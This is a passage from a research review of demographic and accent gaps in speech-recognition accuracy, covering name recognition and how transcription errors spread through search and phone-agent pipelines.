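Suppose the error rate is a for the worse-served group and b for the better-served group. The absolute gap is a − b and the relative gap is a / b. When a recogniser improves, the absolute gap can shrink because a falls by more percentage points than b, while the relative gap grows because b falls by a larger proportion than a.

For example, between the first and last recognisers in the table, Wav2Vec2-large and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the error rate falls by 33 points for Black speakers and 24 points for white speakers, so the absolute gap shrinks from 15.3 points to 5.7. But in relative terms the rate falls by 80% for Black speakers and 89% for white speakers, so the ratio rises from 1.6 to 3.0. As b approaches zero, the ratio can become very large even if few words are wrong in either group.

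Conversely, the ratio between ethnic groups' error rates can fall when recognition gets worse. When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30% of the audio, the ratio fell for all nine recognisers because every group now had a high error rate. A recogniser with a low ratio may therefore serve everyone badly. Publishing each group's error rate avoids this problem, since readers can calculate either measure from those rates.

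Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, found the same divergence when they pruned a recogniser, which means removing parts of the model so that it needs less computation to run. They connected the sound-processing half of Whisper, which has 32 layers in its large version, to a language model. Then they removed layers two at a time and retrained the connection after each cut. The table gives the WER on Fair-Speech.

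| Group | No layers removed | 2 removed | 4 removed | 8 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 13.7% | 13.1% | 16.3% | 26.5% |
| Native Hawaiian | 13.4% | 13.7% | 17.8% | 31.4% |
| Hispanic | 20.0% | 19.2% | 22.5% | 33.9% |
| White | 20.6% | 20.1% | 22.7% | 31.7% |
| Native American | 21.5% | 19.0% | 22.1% | 33.5% |
| Middle Eastern and North African | 23.0% | 22.3% | 26.0% | 37.3% |
| Black | 27.2% | 28.1% | 34.3% | 51.0% |
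| All speakers | 21.6% | 21.1% | 25.2% | 37.6% |

Removing two layers slightly improved the overall error rate, but the rate for Black speakers rose by 0.9 points. A developer who checked only the overall rate would have seen a smaller, more accurate model. Removing eight layers widened the gap between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 24.5 points, although the ratio of their error rates fell slightly, from 1.99 to 1.92. The ratio between Black and white speakers rose from 1.3 to 1.6, so the choice of comparison group also matters.

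Even before pruning, this recogniser was much less accurate than current ones such as Whisper-large-v3, which has an overall WER of 7.8% in Fair-Speech. Pruning also did not always cause this hidden harm. With the small and medium versions of Whisper, the first cut raised the overall error rate noticeably. In Common Voice, speakers with Indian and other South Asian accents had about 1.4 times the error rate of US speakers both before pruning and after it removed eight layers.

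### Invented text

Whisper predicts each word partly from the words it has already written, so it can produce fluent text that nobody said. On Indian-accented recordings in Common Voice, Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper-large-v3 inserted 9.6 words for every 100 spoken, compared with 1.0 on US accents. The five recognisers with large language models all inserted fewer than 3.1 per 100 on the Indian-accented speech. Because of its insertions, Whisper-large-v3 had a higher word error rate on Indian accents (19.0%) than the much smaller Whisper-small (17.6%).

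Many of the insertions were loops such as "the 1st day of the 1st day of", which are easy to spot in a transcript. About 9% added new content, as when "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" became "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". An agent that receives the altered sentence has no sign that anything went wrong.

Silence can cause such errors. Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence at a random point in each recording. When the silence was a quarter as long as the recording, the ratio of Whisper-small's error rate on the worst-served accent to its rate on the best-served accent rose from 3.2 to 15.0. The error rate for African accents more than quadrupled, while the rate for Canadian accents barely changed. With longer silences, the ratio fell almost to its original level.

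With Whisper-large-v3, by contrast, when the silence was three quarters as long as the recording, the word error rate fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents but rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for accents from England. So the group that silence harms can change with the version of the model and the length of the pause. Callers often pause, for instance to look for an order number, so an agent built on Whisper would need a safeguard for this.

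*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial services on interviews with 321 speakers with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, and 216 speakers without it. The word error rate (WER) was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for the speakers with aphasia on every service.

The researchers checked a subset of Whisper's transcripts by hand and confirmed invented text in 56, 53 of them from speakers with aphasia. The other five services produced no invented text. Invented text was more likely when a larger share of the recording contained no speech. The transcripts date from October 2023, and at least Google has since replaced the model tested.

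Mei and colleagues quote an earlier case in which a speaker mentioned "a fairly serious strain of viral something" and Whisper's transcript added that the speaker had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". They recommend reporting the rate of invented text separately because word error rate (WER) counts such text like any other insertion.

### Languages and districts in India

Most of these audits concern English in the United States. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recognisers on unscripted telephone-style conversations in 15 Indian languages. The 36,691 speakers recorded themselves through an online platform, often on cheap phones with weak connections. The researchers chose recordings from 139 regional clusters in proportion to population.

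The most accurate system overall, Sarvam Audio, had a word error rate (WER) of 5.0% in Hindi, 20.9% in Bhojpuri and 24.8% in Maithili. The average WER of four recognisers that support all 15 languages ranged from about 4% in the district of Nainital to 44% in Mannarakkat. These district figures reflect differences in language, dialect and recording conditions, so they do not measure the effect of accent alone. Rates can be even higher for migrants, such as Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu, for whom the WER was between 55% and 65%.

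Differences by gender and income were small in comparison. The recognisers did about 3 to 4 points better for women and slightly worse for people with higher incomes, who may mix languages more.

Error rates were higher on short recordings, which give the recogniser little context. Amazon's WER was 10% on recordings longer than five seconds and 19% on those under two seconds. An answer to "What is your surname?" usually takes less than two seconds.

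The researchers removed the recordings with the lowest sound quality, so error rates for callers with bad connections could be higher in practice. Speech recognisers produced the first drafts of the reference transcripts, and for four languages that recogniser was Indic Conformer, which was also one of the systems tested. Native speakers corrected the drafts over several rounds, but some of Indic Conformer's spellings may have remained and improved its score.

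### Why audits give different answers

Audits reach different results partly because they test different groups of speakers. In Fair-Speech, men have up to 2.4 times the error rate of women, depending on the recogniser, while in Common Voice the two rates are almost equal. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, point out that men in Fair-Speech are much more likely than women to be Black. They ran three recognisers on the recordings and compared groups of speakers only when they matched on every other recorded trait. In these comparisons, the overall differences by gender and age were no longer significant, but Black speakers still had higher error rates and white speakers lower ones.

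Native English speakers in Fair-Speech seem to have higher error rates than several groups of non-native speakers. Using the same method, Herron and colleagues found that this was true only of Black native speakers.

Two papers disagree about whether the speakers in Fair-Speech read from a script. Ginjala and colleagues write that everyone read the same sentences, so differences in WER must come from the sound or the recogniser. Herron and colleagues write that the speakers gave commands without reading them. If the speakers chose their own words, some of the difference in WER could come from what they said.

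The number of speakers also limits what an audit can detect. Herron and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10-point difference in WER takes about 35 speakers per group, if error rates typically vary by 15 points between speakers. A 5-point difference would take four times as many. More recordings from the same people do not make up for too few speakers, because a few individuals may be unusual for their group. The 2020 audit had enough speakers to detect a 10-point difference, but Scott and colleagues had only four per group, which is too few.

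Herron and colleagues also removed the noisiest recordings and speakers with extremely high error rates. This makes group averages more stable, but it excludes the kinds of callers an agent is most likely to fail on a real phone line.

#### Text cleaning

Two auditors can get different error rates from the same transcripts if they clean them differently before scoring. Mei and colleagues give the example of a speaker with aphasia who says "H- h- he he wanted to, they were um, ball" before restarting the last phrase. An auditor can keep every sound, or remove fillers, broken-off words and repetitions until only "He wanted to, they were having a ball" is left. For speakers with aphasia, Whisper scored significantly better than Amazon's service with little cleaning, but Amazon's service scored better with the most thorough cleaning. One reason is that Amazon's service kept fillers and fragments,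 while Whisper often left out repetitions by itself.

All six people with aphasia who answered a question about this preferred the shortest version. That standard is sensible for dictating a message, but it could hide errors that matter for an agent. If a caller's zip code contains "five five", a rule that deletes repeated words would count a transcript with a single "five" as correct.

Spelling causes similar problems in Indian languages. Many words, especially those borrowed from English, have several accepted spellings, so scoring against a single reference spelling can count a correctly recognised word as an error. Bhogale and colleagues therefore compared each transcript with a set of permitted variants.

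Grouping speakers broadly can hide differences in accuracy as much as applying a single cleaning rule can. In the aphasia audit, the average WER was 7% for speakers without aphasia, 13% for those with fluent aphasia and 21% for those with non-fluent aphasia, who struggle to produce words. Whisper ranked third of the six services for the mildest type of aphasia and last for the most severe, so one overall ranking could lead some users to choose the wrong service.

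#### Training seeds

Training a model involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which are determined by a number called the seed. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted the recogniser Granite-Speech-2B six times, changing only the seed. The six versions' word error rates had a spread of only 0.04 points on a standard test of clear audiobook speech, but 4.68 points for Black speakers in Fair-Speech. The usual 95% confidence interval for one version was only 1.76 points wide, because it accounts only for the choice of test recordings and not for the randomness of training.

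This casts doubt on some finer comparisons between models, including Ginjala and colleagues' suggestion in the decoder study that recognisers are fairer across accents when they compress the audio less. In the new experiment, the researchers varied the compression and kept the rest of the design fixed. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in their main measure of the ethnic gap and compression for 8%, although compression mattered more for age and gender. The seed had less effect when they used more, and more varied, training data.

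They estimate that the highest-to-lowest ratios of two models should differ by more than 0.77 before a difference between ethnic groups is treated as meaningful. This threshold comes from one recogniser, so it is only a rough guide for others. By that standard, Whisper-large-v3 (3.1) and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (3.0) are indistinguishable, and Granite-Speech-8B (2.3) is only just better than Whisper. The pruning study used one seed, so the 0.9-point rise for Black speakers after the first cut could also be chance, but the rise of almost 24 points after eight layers were cut is much too large to be.

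A gap in error rates between groups affects callers in the same way whether it comes from the recogniser's design or from the random seed used in training. A company that retrains its recogniser should audit each new version, because two versions with the same score on a standard test can have quite different error rates for the same group.

### From errors to decisions

None of these audits examined how anyone used the transcripts. They tested recognisers on interviews, conversations, read sentences, word lists and commands, none of which involved finding an account or checking an identity. Koenecke and colleagues warn that errors could harm Black applicants if employers use recognisers to evaluate job interviews, but they did not test whether any error changed an evaluation.

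Some auditors use a cut-off in word error rate (WER) to judge when a transcript stops being useful, and their cut-offs differ widely. Koenecke and colleagues use 50%, Kolluri and colleagues 40%, and Bhogale and colleagues 20%. None of them derived the cut-off from task results, and no single cut-off could suit every task, because the outcome depends on which words are wrong.

To find out whether a recognition error changed a decision, researchers have to run the same task on both the recogniser's output and the reference transcript. The recordings have to contain the names, addresses and codes that such decisions depend on.

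## Tests of how well personal and place names are recognised

Tests of names score only the words that an account search or a delivery depends on, whereas audits by accent and dialect give every word equal weight. Speech recognisers often do much worse on names than on speech as a whole.

### Why names are hard

Many names are rare in the recordings used to train speech recognisers. Gaido, Negri and Turchi (2022), in *Who Are We Talking About?*, trained a recogniser on English talks and European Parliament speeches, then tested it on the names of people mentioned in other speeches from the parliament. Its word error rate on parliamentary speech was 14%, but it got only 38% of the name words right. It got 56% right among name words that had occurred at least three times in the training data, and 5% among the rest.

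Spelling adds to the difficulty, because a recogniser trained on English learns which letters English uses for each sound, and other languages use different ones. The Danish surname "Jensen" begins with a sound that English writes with a Y, and the recogniser transcribed the name as "Youngsen".

The surrounding words seldom help identify a name, because almost any surname fits after "my name is". In Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*, error rates rise steadily as words become harder to predict, and they stay high for unpredictable words even in careful speech recorded in good conditions. A wrong name can also leave a sentence that still reads well, which gives a language model little evidence of the error. Speech Technology's *The Proper Noun Problem in Speech Recognition*, a trade-magazine column, gives the example of "Yamato" turning into "Amado".

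A recogniser's expectations about likely words can worsen its errors on names. In *AfriNames*, Olatunji, Afonja and colleagues (2023) tested the sentence "Ifeadigo has been living at Kaduna with his wife Chiamaka Orajimetochukwu", and Microsoft's service returned only "if you're diego". They suspect that the service replaced an unfamiliar name with familiar words, then dropped the rest of the sentence because its confidence was low.

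### How word error rate hides names

If names make up a share s of all words, and the error rate on names is d points higher than on other words, the names add s × d points to the word error rate (WER). In the dictation test in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, names made up only 1.7% of the words, so a deficit of 9.7 points on names barely changed the WER of Deepgram's recogniser. Even if a recogniser got every name word wrong, those errors would account for only 1.7 points of its WER.

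Names can make up a larger share of the words in short phone answers. In "I'm on Alemany", one word in three is a name, so the same 9.7-point deficit would add more than 3 points to the word error rate.

Word error rate (WER) can hide improvements in name recognition as well as errors. When Gaido and colleagues retrained their recogniser on speech in several languages, the share of name words it got right rose from 38% to 46%. Its WER fell by only 0.4 points on parliamentary speeches and rose by 0.7 points on talks.

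The dictation study is weak evidence that recognisers have a general problem with names. It compared 13 set-ups of 11 systems, and all 13 transcribed names less accurately than other words. For six set-ups, the 95% confidence interval of the gap excluded zero, but only Deepgram's gap was still clear after correcting for 13 comparisons. In messages recorded in a quiet room, no set-up had a clear gap, not even Deepgram's. Deepgram also ran without its custom vocabulary option, which might have helped.

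One person read all the English messages, so the study cannot compare groups of speakers. The names belonged to people, products and apps, such as "Maria" and "Notion", and the best set-up transcribed 95% of them correctly. Current recognisers may therefore transcribe familiar names well, which makes it more important to find out whose names are unfamiliar.

According to the Speech Technology column, the US standards institute NIST used case-sensitive scoring, which checks capitalisation, as a proxy for accuracy on names in three languages. This proxy would work poorly on the dictation messages, where only 156 of the 327 words capitalised mid-sentence were names.

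### The origin of a name and the accent of a speaker

A speech recogniser could get Anya Kovacs's name wrong because her surname is Hungarian or because she has an accent. If the surname is the problem, an AI agent will make the same errors for a native English speaker named Kovacs as for a recent immigrant with that surname.

Gaido and colleagues recorded the nationality of the person named separately from that of the speaker. If a German politician mentions Macron, for instance, the name is French and the speaker German. At first the recogniser got 52% of British name words right and 36% of the others, but British names were also about twice as common in its training data. The researchers therefore removed recordings containing British names until both groups were equally common on average. They did this three times, choosing the recordings at random each time, and ran a similar experiment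 for the nationality of the speaker. They also tested three systems that translate English speech into French, Spanish or Italian.

| Comparison after balancing the training data | British | Other | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person named, recogniser | 42.9% | 29.1% | 13.8 |
| Person named, average of all four systems | 32.8% | 23.6% | 9.2 |
| Speaker, recogniser | 29.9% | 33.3% | −3.4 |
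| Speaker, average of all four systems | 28.0% | 25.3% | 2.8 |

The origin of the name still made a difference when frequency did not, and Gaido and colleagues conclude that the speaker's nationality has a negligible effect. However, the recogniser's percentages correspond to only about 130 name words, 21 of them British, so one word changes the score for British names by almost 5 points.

The conclusion about speakers may also not generalise, because they were members of the European Parliament and the training data included speeches from the same parliament, so the recogniser had been trained on similar accents. Nationality is also only a rough guide to how someone speaks English. The experiment gives some reason to think that foreign names are hard to recognise whoever says them, but it can't rule out a large effect of accent for recognisers trained on less speech with those accents.

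Training on more languages raised accuracy for every group of names, but unevenly. Accuracy on British names rose from 52% to 67%. Accuracy on other names rose from 33% to 50% if they came from one of the added languages, but only from 37% to 39% if they didn't. As a result, the gap between British and other names grew from 17 points to 24.

### Street names in San Francisco

Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, kept the names the same and varied the speakers. They asked 78 people in the United States, with a range of first languages, to record 29 San Francisco street names in sentences like "I'm on Alemany". They ran the 2,262 recordings through 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft. They accepted some spellings that sound the same, such as "Servantes" for "Cervantes".

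Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), a later account of the same study, reports that the models on average got 64% of street names right for people who spoke only English and 46% for people whose primary language was not English. Whisper-Large had an error rate of 27% on the street names, about twice its usual word error rate of 14%.

Since everyone said the same words, the 18-point gap must come from the speakers or their recordings. Accent is the most likely cause, though some speakers may also have been reading a name they had never heard. The gap limits what can be concluded from the parliamentary speeches, where nationality hardly mattered. The public version of the dataset combines 47 of the original participants with 45 new ones. Of these 92 people, only 12 speak just English and 14 have another primary language. By the sample-size rule of Herron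 and colleagues, detecting an 18-point gap requires about 11 speakers per group. If the original groups were similar in size, they were just large enough to show the overall difference, but too small to compare, for example, Mandarin and Spanish speakers.

The average error rate over all speakers is less certain. Zhou and colleagues report 44% in their paper of February 12, 2026, while Together AI gives 39% eleven days later. Both accounts give the same number of speakers, number of models and accuracy for each group, and neither explains the change in the average. The larger public dataset is not the reason, because Together AI also describes the original 78 speakers. Both averages lie between the error rates of the two language groups, 36% and 54%, so either is consistent with those rates.

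In the simple model of retries, one independent retry widens the gap between two groups if their success rates add up to less than 100%. The rates for the street names add up to 110%, so a retry would narrow the gap slightly, from 18 points to 16. For Gaido and colleagues' recogniser after balancing, the rates for British and other names add up to 72%, so a retry would widen the gap from 14 points to 18. In practice, many errors on names would recur, so a retry would change little in either case.

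#### From errors to miles

An error rate counts all wrong streets equally, however far they are from the right one. Zhou and colleagues therefore used Google Maps to look up the names transcribed by Whisper-Base, one of the smaller versions of Whisper, and measured how far each result was from the street the speaker had meant. The average distance was 2.40 miles for people whose primary language was not English and 1.26 miles for people who spoke only English.

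Together AI's description suggests that these averages cover only the names that Whisper-Base got wrong. If so, the difference per request would be more than two to one, because speakers in the first group were misunderstood more often and each mistake also took them farther away.

Zhou and colleagues also estimated that such errors could cost taxi passengers in San Francisco $2.1 million a year, at about $4 per error, and cause 43,500 hours of delay. They call this a lower bound because it uses the error rates of English speakers for everyone. But the calculation also covers every taxi trip in the city, although not every passenger orders by voice and some would notice the mistake before the taxi set off, so the estimate is better treated as an illustration than a forecast.

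#### Training on synthetic speech

To reduce the errors, Zhou and colleagues first tried to clone accented voices with XTTS, an open-source speech program. It copied the voice but lost the accent, so a German speaker sounded American. They then had XTTS read sentences in another language that contained a street name, such as "Estoy en Washington". The program pronounced "Washington" with Spanish sounds, and the researchers extracted that word for training. They repeated this in 16 languages and retrained Whisper-Base on fewer than 1,000 samples.

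The retrained model did better on the real recordings, but accounts of how much differ. The paper's abstract gives an improvement of nearly 60% for people whose primary language is not English. Its results section gives 116% for them and 60% for multilingual speakers. Together AI's summary reports up to 60% fewer errors, whereas its main text reports a 60% improvement in accuracy. If a model got 40% of names right, a 60% improvement in accuracy would bring it to 64%, while 60% fewer errors would bring it to 76%.

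Training on a variety of accents seems to have mattered more than training on any particular one. Training on all 16 languages raised overall accuracy by 28% in relative terms, while training on a single language raised it by an average of 12% to 18%. Speakers of a language did not benefit more from training on that language, and Vietnamese speakers benefited even though the text-to-speech model XTTS does not support Vietnamese.

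The method works best when the developer knows the names in advance. When Zhou and colleagues trained the model on street names other than the ones they tested, overall accuracy barely changed. Speakers with the worst results improved most, but they also had the most room to improve. A city can download a list of its streets, and a shop could use the surnames in its customer database, but an agent that registers new customers has no such list.

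### African names

AfriNames makes the opposite comparison to the street-name study, because all its speakers have African accents and the names vary. Olatunji and colleagues started with English sentences, replaced many of the names with African ones, and paid people to read the sentences aloud. The full collection has about 200 hours of speech from 2,463 speakers. The table gives the WER of several recognisers on test sentences. The versions tested are now more than three years old.

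| Recogniser | No names | Any names | African names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large | 18.7% | 30.0% | 41.2% |
| Whisper-medium | 20.6% | 35.2% | 48.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | 27.3% | 40.2% | 50.9% |
| Amazon | 27.9% | 42.6% | 55.6% |
| Google | 46.4% | 60.3% | 70.0% |
| Whisper-medium, retrained | 17.2% | 19.8% | 10.8% |

Each of the first five recognisers did worst on sentences with African names. The speakers had African accents in every column, so accent alone can't explain this. Some of the increase arises because WER counts several errors when a recogniser splits one long name into several words. Whisper-large wrote "or rajimu, to chukwu" for "Orajimetochukwu", which counts as one substitution and three insertions.

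The last row shows Whisper-medium after Olatunji and colleagues retrained it on their African recordings. Its WER on sentences with African names fell from 48.8% to 10.8%, which was lower than its WER on sentences without names. But when the researchers compared only the letters of the African names, the error rate fell much less, from 91% to 70%, possibly because most of the sentences with African names came from 140 templates, each filled with many different names. The model could have learned the templates while still misspelling the names.

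The true error rate on names is probably below 70%, because the letter score relies on a program to find the names in both transcripts. If the program overlooks a badly misspelt name, every letter of that name counts as missing. Still, a developer who looked only at the WER of 10.8% would conclude that the retrained model had almost solved the problem.

### Finding the name in a transcript

Before an agent can search for a name, it has to pick the name out of the caller's sentence. Older systems used a separate program for this. In *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, Mishra, He and Belli (2020) tested six such programs on typed text. They put 123 first names into sentences such as "Alya told Jasmine that Andrew could pay with cash". The names belonged to eight groups, defined by gender and by whether the names were typical of Black, white, Hispanic or Muslim people.

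Five of the six programs recognised white names best. Stanford's CoreNLP identified 97% of white women's names as names of people and 79% of Black women's. The small version of the program spaCy identified 77% of white men's names and 30% of Black women's. The software often mistook "Santiago" and "Jana" for places. ELMo, which had the smallest differences between groups, represents a word using its letters, so it depends less on whether the whole name appeared in its training data. A program whose word data had already been corrected for gender and ethnic bias did no better than the others.

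These sentences had no speech recognition errors, so the results describe a separate disadvantage that can add to mishearing. Mishra and colleagues also found that accuracy fell so sharply without capital letters that differences between groups were no longer evident. Some speech recognisers produce text without capitals, and an older system working from such text might have missed names of every kind. Current agents usually use a large language model to identify names, so the 2020 percentages do not apply to them.

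### From a misheard name to a record

Jaro–Winkler similarity, a common measure for approximate matching, runs from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical text. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) gives a score of 0.97 for "Robert" and "Roberta", although they probably belong to different people, and only 0.50 for "Robert" and "Bob". By the same formula, "Kovaks" scores 0.93 against "Kovacs", and "Novak" scores 0.70. A search that accepted everything above 0.9 would find Anya Kovacs's account from "Kovaks" but not from "Novak", and would also offer Roberta's account to Robert.

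Such a search helps only when the recogniser gets a name nearly right. Gaido and colleagues sorted their recogniser's errors by hand. Some were small misspellings, such as "Kozulin" for "Kazulin", which a similarity score can often repair. It cannot repair errors where the recogniser left the name out, turned "Ingrid Betancourt" into "English Tibetan core", or replaced "Mr Allister" with "Mr Muhammadi". Replacing one name with another is the most dangerous error for an account search, because another customer may have the substituted name.

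After training on more languages, the recogniser misspelled names from the added languages more often but omitted them or wrote wrong names less often, which would make approximate matching more useful. For names from languages that were still missing, it left out fewer names but wrote different names or other words instead. An agent will ask again if it receives no name, but may search for a wrong one.

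#### Matching by sound

Other searches compare how names sound. *Cross-Language Personal Name Mapping* (2014) describes two well-known methods, Soundex and Metaphone, both designed for English names. Soundex keeps the first letter of a name and turns some later consonants into digits to make a four-character code. "Kovacs" and "Kovaks" both become K120, so the search treats them as the same name.

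Soundex fails with one of the AfriNames transcripts, in which Whisper-large wrote "shiamaka" for "Chiamaka". The two spellings sound alike, but their codes are S520 and C520. Arabic names also cause failed searches because many have several accepted English spellings. A recogniser may choose a correct spelling that differs from the one on the customer's account, and an exact search then fails even though the recogniser made no error.

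#### Too many candidates

People with common names face the opposite risk, that a search finds someone else. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) describes an attempt to link graduates of US universities to the scientific papers they wrote. When a graduate and a paper's author shared a name that software classed as East Asian, only about 6% of the possible links were correct, probably because many people share these names and the names resemble each other. The researchers used other information, such as citations and the text of the papers, to choose among the possible links.

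The 6% fits what Shahbazi and colleagues found for groups whose names resemble each other. However, it is not an error rate for finished searches, and an ordinary shop has far fewer customers than there are scientific authors.

#### Speakers at council meetings

Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, used Whisper to transcribe more than 75,000 hours of council meetings from 115 Californian cities. Members of the public nearly always give their names before they speak. The researchers used a language model to extract these names from the transcripts, then searched the voter register for each speaker, allowing for misspellings.

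About 70% of the names matched a voter. To check for bias, Martin and Venugopal used software that guesses a name's origin. Names it classed as African matched least often, making up 3.7% of the matched names and 6.2% of the unmatched ones. Given the overall match rate, these shares imply that about 58% of these names matched, compared with about 71% of all other names. The differences for the other broad groups were smaller.

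The 13-point gap can't be attributed to speech recognition alone. People who are not registered to vote, including residents without citizenship, have no record to match. The language model also made mistakes. Its surnames exactly matched the human labels for 74% of the speakers named by both the model and the human labellers, and most mismatches arose because the model attached a name to the wrong speaker.

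The guesses about origin are uncertain too, because the software worked from the transcribed names. If Whisper garbled a name, the software may have classified it as African only because it was unfamiliar. One of the study's two examples of an African-origin name is "Zuzka Ejena", and Zuzka is a Czech and Slovak first name. To separate these causes, researchers would need to repeat the search with the speakers' real names. The result is still a warning for phone agents, because the search was designed to tolerate transcription errors. Whether a failed search also leads to a failed call depends on what the agent does next, which simulated calls can test.

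Guessing a person's ethnicity from a name is unreliable even when the spelling is correct. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) tested a method that combines first names, surnames and places of residence. It classified 65% of Asian men correctly but only 55% of Asian women, and about half of this difference came from women who had the surname of a partner of another race. A recogniser's errors on names also depend on the name itself. A lookup may work for an Asian woman who has taken the surname Miller but fail for her brother, so tests that group people by name origin and tests that group them by ethnicity can produce different results about who is worse served.

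## Experiments that feed recognition errors to downstream systems and readers

Several experiments compare how search systems, language models and human viewers respond to correct text and to text with recognition errors. Other experiments keep the words the same and change only the voice or the name, to look for unequal treatment not caused by misheard words.

### Spoken questions and multi-step searches

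In *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, Bao (2026) tested systems that answer a question by searching a collection of documents and giving the passages they find to a language model. Answering each question takes facts from several documents. To tell which of two films has the older director, for instance, a system must find both films, then their directors, then the directors' dates of birth.

Bao took 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks and had speech software read them aloud in four English voices: US, Indian, Filipino and Nigerian. Whisper-large-v3 transcribed the 12,000 recordings. Four search systems then answered every question from the transcripts and from the original text, with GPT-4o mini writing the answers:

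- simple search looks once for passages that resemble the question;
- graph search links the people, places and works in the documents into a network, and starts from the names in the question;
- repeated search runs up to three rounds, with the language model writing a new query each time;
- combined search runs these repeated rounds on the network.

Whisper made the most errors on the Nigerian voice in all three benchmarks. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer.

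| Benchmark and system | Original text | US voice | Nigerian voice | Loss, text to Nigerian voice | Gap, US to Nigerian voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, simple | 61.7 | 57.4 | 51.3 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| HotpotQA, combined | 73.0 | 68.8 | 58.8 | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, simple | 46.8 | 39.9 | 33.1 | 13.7 | 6.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, combined | 64.5 | 56.2 | 45.0 | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| MuSiQue, simple | 28.2 | 26.4 | 23.9 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
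| MuSiQue, combined | 38.1 | 33.9 | 30.9 | 7.2 | 3.0 |

With the Nigerian voice, combined search lost between 36% and 67% more points than simple search, and Bao concludes that complex methods amplify recognition errors. Part of the difference arises because combined search scored higher on the original text. As a share of each method's score on that text, the loss was only 1 to 4 percentage points larger for combined search.

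In every benchmark, the gap between the US and Nigerian voices was also larger in search scores than in word error rates, so testing the recogniser alone would have understated it. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, the word error rates were 13.6% for the US voices and 17.1% for the Nigerian voices, a difference of 3.5 points, while the scores for combined search differed by 11.2.

Even so, combined search gave better answers for the Nigerian voice than simple search did in all three benchmarks. A developer who switched to simple search would narrow the gap by giving everyone worse answers. In HotpotQA, graph search without the repeated rounds scored highest for the Nigerian voice, at 59.5.

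#### How one wrong name breaks a search

One question was whether *Hanuman Patal Vijay* or *Young and Dangerous: The Prequel* had the older director. Whisper transcribed the first title from the Nigerian voice as "Honourable Peter Vijay". Simple search then found mostly passages about the other film, and the language model gave that film as the answer. Graph search could still start from "Vijay" and earned half marks. Combined search also had "Vijay" to start from, but its follow-up queries used "Honourable Peter Vijay", so it lost the useful part of the title and scored zero.

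Whisper transcribed "Patal" as "Patil" when the US voice said it. This one-letter error did not affect the systems that search once, but it lowered the scores of both systems that search repeatedly by a third.

When a system answered a question correctly from the original text but not from the transcript, the most common problem was a damaged name. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, which has many names, damaged names appeared in 87% to 96% of these cases, depending on the system and voice. For simple search, damaged numbers or dates appeared in only 4% of these cases. A program labelled the errors by fixed rules, so the percentages are approximate.

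The balance could differ in other tasks. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), which examines British accents and tool calls in financial voice assistants, lists amounts, dates and merchant names among the words that speech recognition often gets wrong.

In HotpotQA, one follow-up query reduced the loss from 10.4 points with simple search to 9.6, because the first passages can contain the correct name. But after three rounds, the loss was 11.5 points.

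Bao also tried two repairs on the Nigerian recordings of 2WikiMultiHopQA. The first transcribed each recording five times with different amounts of randomness and searched with every version. It recovered at most 2.5% of the loss, which suggests that errors on names tend to recur. This may not hold when a caller repeats a name, because the recogniser then gets a new recording. The second repair replaced each name with a similar-sounding one from the documents and recovered between 4% and 11% of the loss.

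#### Why Bao claims no fairness result

The experiment used one synthetic voice per accent, so a difference between the US and Nigerian recordings could reflect those two voices rather than the accents. To check that the synthetic speech was not unusually hard to transcribe, Bao ran Whisper on 500 recordings of real Nigerian-accented speech. The word error rate was 28.9%, compared with 17.1% for the synthetic Nigerian-accented voice in 2WikiMultiHopQA, and Whisper got a name wrong in 52% of the real recordings that contained one.

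The synthetic voice therefore did not exaggerate the errors. But the real recordings were of general speech, not questions for the search systems, so the full test used no questions spoken by real people. Bao treats the four voices as four levels of recognition error and mentions fairness only as a possible implication. The experiment is good evidence of how a wrong name spreads through a search, but only weak evidence of how much worse any group of people would fare.

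### Whether the language model asks, repairs or carries on

Unlike the search systems, a phone agent can ask what the speaker meant. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses only text to test how the language model inside a cascade behaves during a call. A second language model plays the caller, and a program can garble a word or split a sentence before the tested model receives it. A simulated database returns an error if the tested model sends it a wrong value.

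The program keeps both the words the caller intended and the words the model received, so a researcher could tell whether the model acted on an error, asked about it, or worked out the right word. But the test provides little evidence on this question. Only 10 of its 490 scenarios contain garbled words and another 43 contain split sentences, and for each model only 32 to 40 scored calls tested either problem. Mishra and colleagues conclude that this is too little to support general claims about recognition errors.

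Another difficulty is that one rating covers both garbled words and split sentences. The lighter form of garbling never changes the facts the caller has to supply, so it could not turn "Kovacs" into "Novak". None of the damage depends on the caller's accent or name, so the test cannot measure a gap between groups.

The other results show that models can still make many errors when almost every word is recognized correctly. Six of the seven models earned 82% to 89% of the points for choosing the right tool, 65% to 78% for sending it the right values, and 42% to 73% for reaching the result the caller wanted. Perfect transcripts would therefore not bring an agent's task completion to 100%, and a comparison between groups has to account for these other failures.

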